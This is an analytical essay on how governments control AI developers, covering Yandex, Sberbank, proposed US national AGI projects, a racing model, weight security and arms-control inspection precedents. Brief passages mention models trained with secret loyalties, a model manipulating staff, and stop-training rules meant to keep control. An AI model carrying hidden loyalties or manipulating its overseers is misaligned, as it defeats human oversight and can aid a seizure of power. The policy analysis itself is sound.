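Yandex, Russia's largest search company, gave the state a veto before the two had a serious dispute. In 2009 it sold Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, a special share for €1, which let the bank block the sale of more than 25% of Yandex to a single buyer. Yandex listed its Dutch parent company in New York two years later, so foreigners could own most of the shares but could not easily take over the company.

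By 2019 some Russian politicians wanted stronger controls. A member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's share price fell sharply. Yandex negotiated a compromise, moving the special share to a new Public Interest Foundation whose board included universities, business groups and Yandex managers. The foundation could block anyone from acquiring 10% or more of the company, nominate two directors and veto deals that would give foreigners Russian users' personal data or important technology. The bill's sponsor then withdrew it.

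After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the special share in Yandex mattered much less than the government's other powers. Russian law already made large news aggregators responsible for what they showed unless it came from registered media, and wartime censorship made it dangerous to carry independent news. In September 2022, Yandex sold its news service and home page to VK, a state-controlled internet company. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, had resigned as chief executive after the EU imposed sanctions on him, and in 2023 he called the invasion "barbaric".

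The Dutch parent decided to leave Russia, but it needed permission from a government commission. Owners from countries that Russia calls "unfriendly" also had to sell for no more than half the market value. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. The rule implies a market value of at least

475 billion ÷ 0.5 = 950 billion roubles,

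so the sellers gave up at least as much as they received. The buyers were Yandex's Russian managers, a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil and several businessmen. They completed the purchase in July 2024. The Russian government had not nationalised Yandex, but it had approved the deal and used a legal rule to cut the price.

Yandex's former parent kept a few small foreign businesses, renamed itself Nebius, and now rents out AI computing power from Amsterdam. In 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion, and in March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in it. Yandex in Moscow kept nearly all the customers and revenue, but it can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips. It built its YandexGPT 5 Pro model partly from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen. The contrast suggests that the Russian government could keep Yandex's search engine and data centres in Russia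 more easily than it could preserve the company's access to foreign chips and investors. The two companies are in different businesses, however, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the effects of Russian control.

### Sberbank as an AI developer

The Russian state owns 50% plus one share of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, so it doesn't need a special share to influence the bank. Sberbank helped write Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and had built a supercomputer with Nvidia chips by the end of that year. It launched GigaChat, a rival to ChatGPT, in 2023.

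The United States put full blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April 2022, and wider export controls cut Russia off from advanced chips. At the start of 2025, President Putin told the government and Sberbank to develop AI with China. That November, the bank published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters. Sberbank was evidently able to train a very large model despite the sanctions, although size is poor evidence of quality. Putin set up a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, which gave the Kremlin another way to direct the bank's work.

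State ownership gives Sberbank a large budget and an assured role in government plans. But the state also relies on its dividends, so spending more on AI can leave less for the Treasury. The Kremlin also can't obtain chips that no Russian factory makes just by ordering their production.

### What each kind of leverage can do

| Company | Main source of leverage | What the government could stop | What it could not provide |
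|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France as customer | A non-European takeover, by law | Home-made advanced chips, or funding on an American scale |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi as owner | Almost any project | Advanced chips without an American licence |
| G42 | The United States as supplier | New chip shipments | A guarantee that G42 stays loyal once it has the chips |
| Yandex | Russian coercive authority | Foreign control, or an exit at full price | The foreign chips and investors it lost |
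| Sberbank | The Russian state as owner | Almost any project | The same chips |

Buying from a company gives a state the mildest form of influence over it, and that influence is strongest when the company has few other buyers. Mistral also sells to large companies such as Airbus and HSBC, so the French army is an important customer but probably not one it must obey. France still benefits, because a company with customers around the world can raise money that the state doesn't have to supply.

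A state owner can set a company's direction and pay for projects that private investors would refuse. This helped G42 and Sberbank build data centres quickly. State ownership did not secure the best chips for either company, and G42 got better chips than Sberbank only because the US government was willing to allow the sales.

Coercion has few drawbacks for the government at first, but many of Yandex's engineers left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Their departure fits the competence–control trade-off, but tighter control of the company explains only part of it, since many left because of the war and conscription.

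A supplier can have power over a company without owning shares in it or having legal authority over it. The United States could use this power against Mistral as well as G42, because both buy American chips. Washington has not asked Mistral for the promises it obtained from G42, but that is because of France's alliance with the United States, rather than anything in France's contracts with Mistral.

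## Whether one government project would be easier to govern than several companies

The Emirati and Russian states control large AI developers but can't make the chips those developers need. American companies design the best chips and train the best models, but the US government owns none of the leading developers. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have predicted that the government will bring this work into a single project, or argued that it should.

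### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site and the companies to work for the national security agencies, perhaps as contractors. He expected the government to get involved because he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this phrase and disputes his argument.

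In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its detailed proposals were less like the Manhattan Project than this wording suggests. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give them priority for scarce supplies. The Manhattan Project's contractors also had priority, but the government owned their plants and everything they made.

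*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes an allied public–private partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The US government leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies pay part of the cost in return for contracts and access to the aircraft. The AI version would begin with one pilot computing cluster. If the pilot went well, the partnership would build larger clusters and absorb the remaining private projects. Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies but make the final decisions itself. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

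Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network, gave the allies more formal power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for 14 kinds of important decision, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. The allies had accepted American dominance only as a temporary arrangement, and an agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

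The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. MacAskill lists nine founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each would also keep one part of the encrypted model weights.

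MacAskill includes the switches and the split weights in case the United States tries to seize the project once AGI exists. They would probably work for a while, but a government with half the chips, and many of the engineers living on its territory, could eventually train a new model to replace the one it couldn't decrypt.

### How far the Genesis Mission is from a Manhattan Project

President Trump's Genesis Mission, which he created by executive order in November 2025, drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project from the start, but its goal is quite different. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports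 that the mission had a first-year group of 297 projects by October 2026. Although the title refers to "Super Intelligence", the awards are mostly grants to research teams.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Anthropic raised roughly 20 times as much in November's share sale. The mission also depends on the companies that a central project would absorb. Eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies keep their models and can continue their own work.

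| Plan | Who would decide | What would happen to other American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | The US government | The project would absorb the leading ones |
| The commission's recommendation | Congress and the agencies it funded | They would take government contracts |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | They would join if the pilot succeeded |
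| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, with allied consent for major decisions | They would have to stop their own frontier training |
| Genesis Mission (existing) | The Energy Department | They carry on as before |

Congress has been reluctant to fund even the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft offered about $468 million for work related to the mission. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress." Groves could hide the Manhattan Project's budget because the country was at war. A peacetime AGI project would cost far more than the Genesis Mission, so its directors would have to defend it in public every year. That would make it slower to start but give legislators a chance to set conditions.

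### Control without a takeover

Other forecasters think a takeover is unlikely because the government can get most of what it wants without one. They expect soft nationalisation, in which officials add controls one at a time. Officials might start with reporting requirements, then place inspectors inside the companies, limit who the companies can sell to, require permission for large training runs and finally appoint directors. The government would take full ownership only as a last resort.

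The price of a takeover is a good reason to believe them. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, nearly twice what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025. Belfield adds that the government could expect long lawsuits if it paid less than the market price, and that it has had little practice running large industries in recent decades. When Belfield wrote in 2024, technology companies made up about a third of the value of the main American share index, so seizing their most promising business could hurt most people with a pension.

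Events in 2026 only partly support the forecast of soft nationalisation. The export order that took Fable 5 offline and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic were attempts to control a company without owning it, and in October Trump ruled out nationalisation. But soft nationalisation is supposed to tighten over time, whereas federal control over release has loosened since January 2025. The forecast is also hard to refute, because almost any new rule can count as a step towards soft nationalisation.

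Soft nationalisation could also be harder for the public to follow than a takeover. Congress would have to vote on a national AGI project, but not on a series of contracts, export orders and informal requests, even if together they gave officials much the same power.

### Racing at home and with China

In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a merger would much reduce racing between American companies. Teams inside one project may still compete for computing power and credit, and regulators could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

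The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American work enough to reduce the pressure to hurry, since a country with a long lead can pause without falling behind. But a merger could also prompt China to merge its own developers, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to stop at the critical moment, however large the American lead.

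Some critics reply that a government project would be slow and bureaucratic, which would be an advantage because it would leave more time to learn how to control AI. This would be true if the project delayed dangerous training while safety research continued. But ordinary bureaucracy delays both, and it doesn't slow developers in Beijing and Hangzhou.

Hadshar and Davidson concede that they would be wrong about China if it lacked the computing power to respond, which looks more plausible now than in 2024. If DeepSeek's founder is right about how far China lags in computing power, merging Chinese developers might not achieve much. Stealing model weights would be a much cheaper way to catch up.

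### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical argument for having fewer competitors. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

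A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team was going to win anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

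1 − µ/(*e* × *n*),

or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five face 80%.

In the formula, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so merging five teams into two reduces the risk only if enmity rises by a factor of less than 2.5. Five companies with an enmity of 0.3 would face a risk of 33%. If governments merged them into two national projects that regarded each other's success as a catastrophe, the risk would rise to 50%.

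Information changes the results too.

| What the teams know | Enmity | µ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, so knowing about rivals' progress can increase the danger. The last row is an exception to the rule about the number of teams. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

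The model leaves out much of what matters here. It assumes that the first AI decides everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that full precautions remove all risk. In the model, a single team with no competitors is therefore perfectly safe, which is unrealistic. The model has no regulator, and teams cannot pause and resume work. It also counts a successful AI as a good outcome for its builder, even if the builder uses it to rule everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues present the model as a simple way to find which factors raise or lower the risk, and its percentages are not forecasts.

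### Protecting the weights

The case for one project seems strongest on security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND sorts defences into five levels, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two are meant to stop hostile states.

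A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail. An attacker who wants any advanced model can target the worst-defended of three companies, and a merger would remove that choice. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that some kinds of openings for an attack become more numerous as people and buildings are added, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could have more of them.

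Take three companies with 100 staff each who can reach the weights, and suppose that a government project replaces them with 1,000 people. There is now one security system instead of three, but 1,000 people to watch instead of 300. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of helping a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% for the three companies, and

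1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for the single project.

To get back to 26%, the project would have to cut the risk per person by about 70%. Strict vetting might be enough, and splitting the work so that few people could reach all the weights would reduce the risk further. But a thief would also have more to gain, because that one system would hold the best Western model. The staff numbers and the 0.1% are invented, so the example shows only that a merger does not automatically improve security.

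Strict security also has drawbacks. Belfield describes what the top levels could involve: citizenship rules, questions about relatives abroad, needing permission to attend foreign conferences, and working in windowless rooms where phones are banned. Many AI researchers would refuse to work like this, which is another example of the competence–control trade-off. The government could impose the same rules on separate companies or help pay for them. Hadshar and Davidson, who note that they are not security experts, see no reason in principle why it couldn't protect several developers.

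### Whether one project would make it easier to seize power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a small group could use the project to take control of the country. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers, but a sole developer could keep its best model for itself. Its leaders might then have abilities that the courts, the press and even most of the army lacked. They could also train the model to have secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of a few people. A merger would remove the rival developers best placed to discover these biases.

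One reply is that a private company could do this too. If a developer used AI to speed up its own research, it might pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer restrained it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a law could require the leader to accept outside oversight of how it trains and uses its models, give the public cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Competition can also help a plotter, since a close race gives a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

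Supporters of a national project can answer that it would at least report to elected officials. That oversight helps if the danger comes from engineers or executives, but not if it comes from the officials themselves. Anthropic was free to publicize its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance. If Claude had belonged to a government project, there would have been no contract to renegotiate, and an employee who objected might have broken the law by telling a reporter.

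### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two assumptions that make people want to race are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

Critics of a single American government AI project argue mainly that it could lead to war with China. A weapon that could defeat a nuclear power would have to overcome that country's ability to retaliate, so China would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project or expected to win. If China didn't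 understand the danger, there would be no race to win. Hiding such an enormous project is unlikely to work. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping pace by stealing the work, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

They add that an AI able to defeat armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that if they kept control, it could give a few Americans the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, also argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

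Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a situation in which each would rather hold back provided the other does. In the order their argument requires, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back too when

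10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/9.

With these scores, an 11% chance that China would hold back is enough to justify the United States doing the same. But those scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that being at an enemy's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state. If holding back alone scored −100 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 93% sure of Chinese restraint. The two countries would still be better off if both held back, but they would need far more trust to do so.

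The argument is effective against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against people who want a general lead in technology and don't expect any single invention to decide a war. The prediction of an attack is also uncertain. Soviet leaders responded to the American bomb by stealing its design and building their own, though they could not have destroyed the Manhattan Project's plants.

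It is also an argument against racing rather than against government ownership. If China believed that OpenAI was about to build such a weapon, the company's private shareholders would hardly reassure it, because Washington could take control later. An official project would still be more alarming, since it would show that the US government had made the race its policy.

### Building in the power to stop

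Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. Under the proposal, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block major decisions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Others would plan for international crises, develop ways to check compliance with a future agreement, and set limits on using AI to do AI research.

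The rules for stopping are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota's factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people and eventually the board. The president could also order a halt. Even without an emergency, a large majority of the board would have to approve starting to train a model, continuing after the first stage, using the model internally or giving it access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to show that the next step was safe.

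Staff could also object formally, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous, and a panel would have to resolve the objection. Szilard's petition never reached Truman, which shows the need for such a channel. Warnings can travel quickly if officials plan for them. In 1959 the United States set up a system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

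Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop training, and that nobody yet knows how to prove a very advanced model is safe. Strict rules would therefore probably force the project to pause. But the government would have created the project to move quickly, so the board would face intense pressure to accept weaker proof. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the Lake Erie permit despite its advisers' doubts, and it had much less at stake in that reactor than a president would have in AGI.

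Most of these features would also suit a private company, and OpenAI already has a central system for halting jobs. A central project could add one set of limits for the whole country, with no American competitor to gain from breaking them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to get part of this benefit without a full merger. Any training run much larger than the last could require a central body's approval, or a public project could train and test the basic model while private companies adapted it and sold access.

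### What depends on design and what depends on rivals

Congress can decide before work begins whether staff may stop a training run, who appoints the board and which outsiders get access to the models. These choices largely determine how easily someone could misuse the project to seize power, although a written rule protects people only while somebody outside the project can enforce it. Racing between American companies also depends mostly on how Congress designs the system, since it could end the racing by merging the companies or reduce it by regulating them.

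The size of the American lead, the number of attempts to steal the weights and the risk of war all depend partly on how threatening the project looks to China. No statute can decide how China responds, but the project's design can influence this a little. Belfield thinks an allied project would be less frightening than a purely American one, because the United States could hardly persuade several governments to join a surprise attack without anyone finding out. An official promise to "race" would make the project look more threatening. The project's security depends on how much its rivals spend on breaking its defences, as well as on the defences it chooses.

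Merging the companies into one government project would be risky to try as an experiment. The government would learn how China reacted only after announcing the project, and by then it might have moved the researchers, chips and model weights to one place. Shared security standards, government help against foreign spies and required approval for the largest training runs would be easier to reverse, so it makes sense to try those first. But these gradual measures might be too slow if AI suddenly began to improve much faster. MacAskill expects that a sudden change in political opinion could lead governments to set up a joint project quickly, and wants a detailed plan ready before that happens.

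## What ownership changes for treaties and inspection

Merging a country's AI developers might slow racing at home, but slowing a rival abroad takes an agreement and a way to verify it. In past arms control, ownership usually mattered less than whether inspectors could tell a weapon from a civilian product and what else they would learn while inspecting. State ownership ought still to make agreement and verification easier, because the officials who sign a treaty can then give orders to the laboratory.

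### Detection and disclosure

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Inspectors need enough information to catch a violation, but a government will keep them out if they could also learn how to defeat its other weapons or copy its companies' products.

The harder it is for an outsider to tell military from civilian activity, the more inspectors need to see. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The distinction is even harder to make if a country can quickly convert civilian activity to military use, or the reverse.

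Inspectors could do more harm when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other drones and about commercial power systems, whereas an inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about tanks or aircraft.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Best prospects, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
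| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with few or no workable agreements, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some changed category over time. They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, so the most useful cases are those in which a technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same.

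In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first missile limits in 1972.

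In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Worsening relations also hurt the talks, although the two governments still signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

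The two governments controlled the rockets and the Shuttle throughout. The 1964 freeze and the satellite talks failed anyway, so state control can't explain why the missile talks later succeeded.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by treaty relied on ownership to make violations easier to detect. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear plants run by national governments, because the same plants could serve peace or war. They proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to judge its purpose.

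The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to a United Nations commission in June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and existing weapons destroyed within three months. It also objected to losing its veto and to an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority.

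The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first reactor. The American and Soviet governments completely controlled their nuclear programmes, so companies were not the obstacle. The plan failed because the United States wanted to keep its bomb until it felt safe, while the Soviet Union wanted to catch up.

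The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, at a time when private companies owned more of the nuclear industry. It required less, letting countries without nuclear weapons run their own reactors if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). West German officials feared that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The officials also saw an advantage in inspection, because it could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

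### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors. Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, just as other countries were joining the treaty, and presented it as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, put its workforce at about 30,000.

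A state with full control of its laboratories could order thousands of people to break the Biological Weapons Convention and keep quiet about it. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade.

Foreign governments learned the most about the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment on a scale that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it the following year.

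State ownership alone does not explain the secret Soviet germ-weapons programme, since American germ-weapons laboratories also belonged to the government and President Nixon ended their offensive work in 1969. A free press and an independent legislature make such a programme harder to hide, whoever owns the laboratories. But the Soviet case is evidence against the idea that a treaty is safer when governments hold the technology.

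### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, subjects private factories to international inspection. Many ordinary products share ingredients with chemical weapons. One precursor of mustard gas is also used in ballpoint-pen ink. The treaty sorts chemicals by danger and requires countries to declare the plants that make or use them above set amounts, whoever owns the plants.

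During the 1980s, chemical associations from the United States, Europe and Japan helped negotiators design the rules, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. Companies got many of the limits they wanted to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a plant that handles the second most dangerous group of chemicals, and 120 hours for most other commercial plants. They normally analyse samples on site, and a company can ask them to stay away from equipment unrelated to the inspection.

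The companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because members must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe report that the American industry could lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. The industry lobbied for the treaty, and the US Senate approved it in April 1997.

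In the late 2010s the treaty's inspectors made 241 industrial visits a year, and roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. If they had chosen plants at random, each would have had about a 4.8% chance of a visit in any year, and the chance of at least one visit in ten years would have been

1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

Inspectors visit the riskier plants more often, but someone making a small batch of nerve agent in an ordinary factory could still reasonably hope to avoid inspection. The treaty lets any member demand a surprise inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, though no government used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

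The best-known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention came from governments. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators found that its air force used sarin and chlorine afterwards. Inspectors can therefore work in thousands of private plants and still miss what a government keeps. This doesn't prove that private owners are more honest, since states have more use for chemical weapons than companies do.

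### Why the biological inspection rules failed

From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

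Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. Inspection posed a greater risk to them than to chemical companies, because a thief can grow a valuable microbe from a trace on a glove or a swab. They also had less reason to accept it, since the draft contained nothing like the chemical treaty's trade restrictions. In 1994 Russian experts toured plants owned by Pfizer under an agreement that followed the Biopreparat revelations, and the experience reportedly made the American industry more hostile to inspection.

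Private ownership was only part of the problem, because Washington also wanted to protect its own biodefence research. Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. The Pentagon wanted to find out whether a terrorist could do the same without attracting attention, and found that one could. The project gave the Americans a fair reason to doubt the draft's inspections, but it also gave them a secret to keep from inspectors.

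Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not fully explain these cases. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical and modern biological technology the same, since in both fields military and civilian work look alike, and armed forces have few uses for the technology while the economy has many. But they put chemical technology in the category where inspection can work and biological technology in the dead zone. Physical differences probably explain more than the scores do. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a dangerous germ culture fits in a flask and can be destroyed in an afternoon. The threat of lost trade and the chemical industry's role in writing the rules seem to have mattered too.

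### Who can let inspectors in

| Treaty | Who owned the sites | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Governments and private power companies | Roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year by the IAEA |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments, universities and drug companies | None |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | The Soviet state, the US government and American contractors | Short-notice visits, and up to 30 inspectors living beside one factory in each country |
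| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mostly private companies, for the industrial visits | 241 industrial visits a year in the late 2010s |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers the closest comparison between state and private ownership. American inspectors watched the gates of a state factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Both inspections lasted until 2001. Hercules had good reasons to cooperate because it made rocket motors for the government. A company that sold little to the government might have resisted more.

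A private owner has legal rights that a government laboratory lacks. If an American chemical company refuses to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials need a warrant from a judge. In practice this has been a small obstacle. The American law that requires the warrant also lets the president turn inspectors away from any site, public or private, if a visit might threaten national security, which is a much larger obstacle. The IAEA has no right to inspect the nuclear-weapons plants of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Governments have generally opened their companies' factories to foreign inspectors more readily than their own weapons plants.

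### Applying the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. An observer can't easily tell a model that plans deliveries from one that plans air strikes, and a company or an army can retrain the first to plan air strikes too. Inspectors might also need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces use the model. Because AI is spreading through the whole economy and most weapons, such an inspection could reveal far more than a visit to a nuclear plant. They therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

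This goes further than the evidence supports. The study's 29 cases are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them, and it deliberately leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI mostly does. According to the study, governments had little to gain from limiting most of those technologies, so the lack of treaties is weak evidence about whether inspection would have worked. Governments that feared losing control of AI would have much more to gain from limiting it.

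The theory also concerns agreements that allow civilian uses and ban military ones. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 article in the magazine The Cairo Review, raises the possibility of a pause in AI development and argues that China would have to take part. Inspectors checking a pause would need to know whether anyone was training a large model, but not what it was for. They would still need access to data centres, so the risk to secrets would remain.

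Ownership would change little about the detection problem. If the US government took over OpenAI, the same model could still write software for a bank or an army. A government could make military use distinguishable by running its military AI on separate networks and special chips, but it could require a contractor to do the same. Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar approach, in which leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that marked military systems so that others could recognise them, and shared advanced technology only with those who followed the rules. They expect companies to join for the same reasons that chemical companies accepted the chemical weapons treaty, above all the fear of losing customers.

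The proposal depends on governments wanting their military AI to be recognisable. The Pentagon has instead bought versions of commercial models. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that a cartel would fail if cheating could bring a large and lasting advantage, which is what people who fear a race to superintelligence expect.

Their account contains one argument against nationalisation. They assume rivals will hear about major advances quickly, because companies want publicity and sell what they build. Foreign governments would probably learn much less about a classified project.

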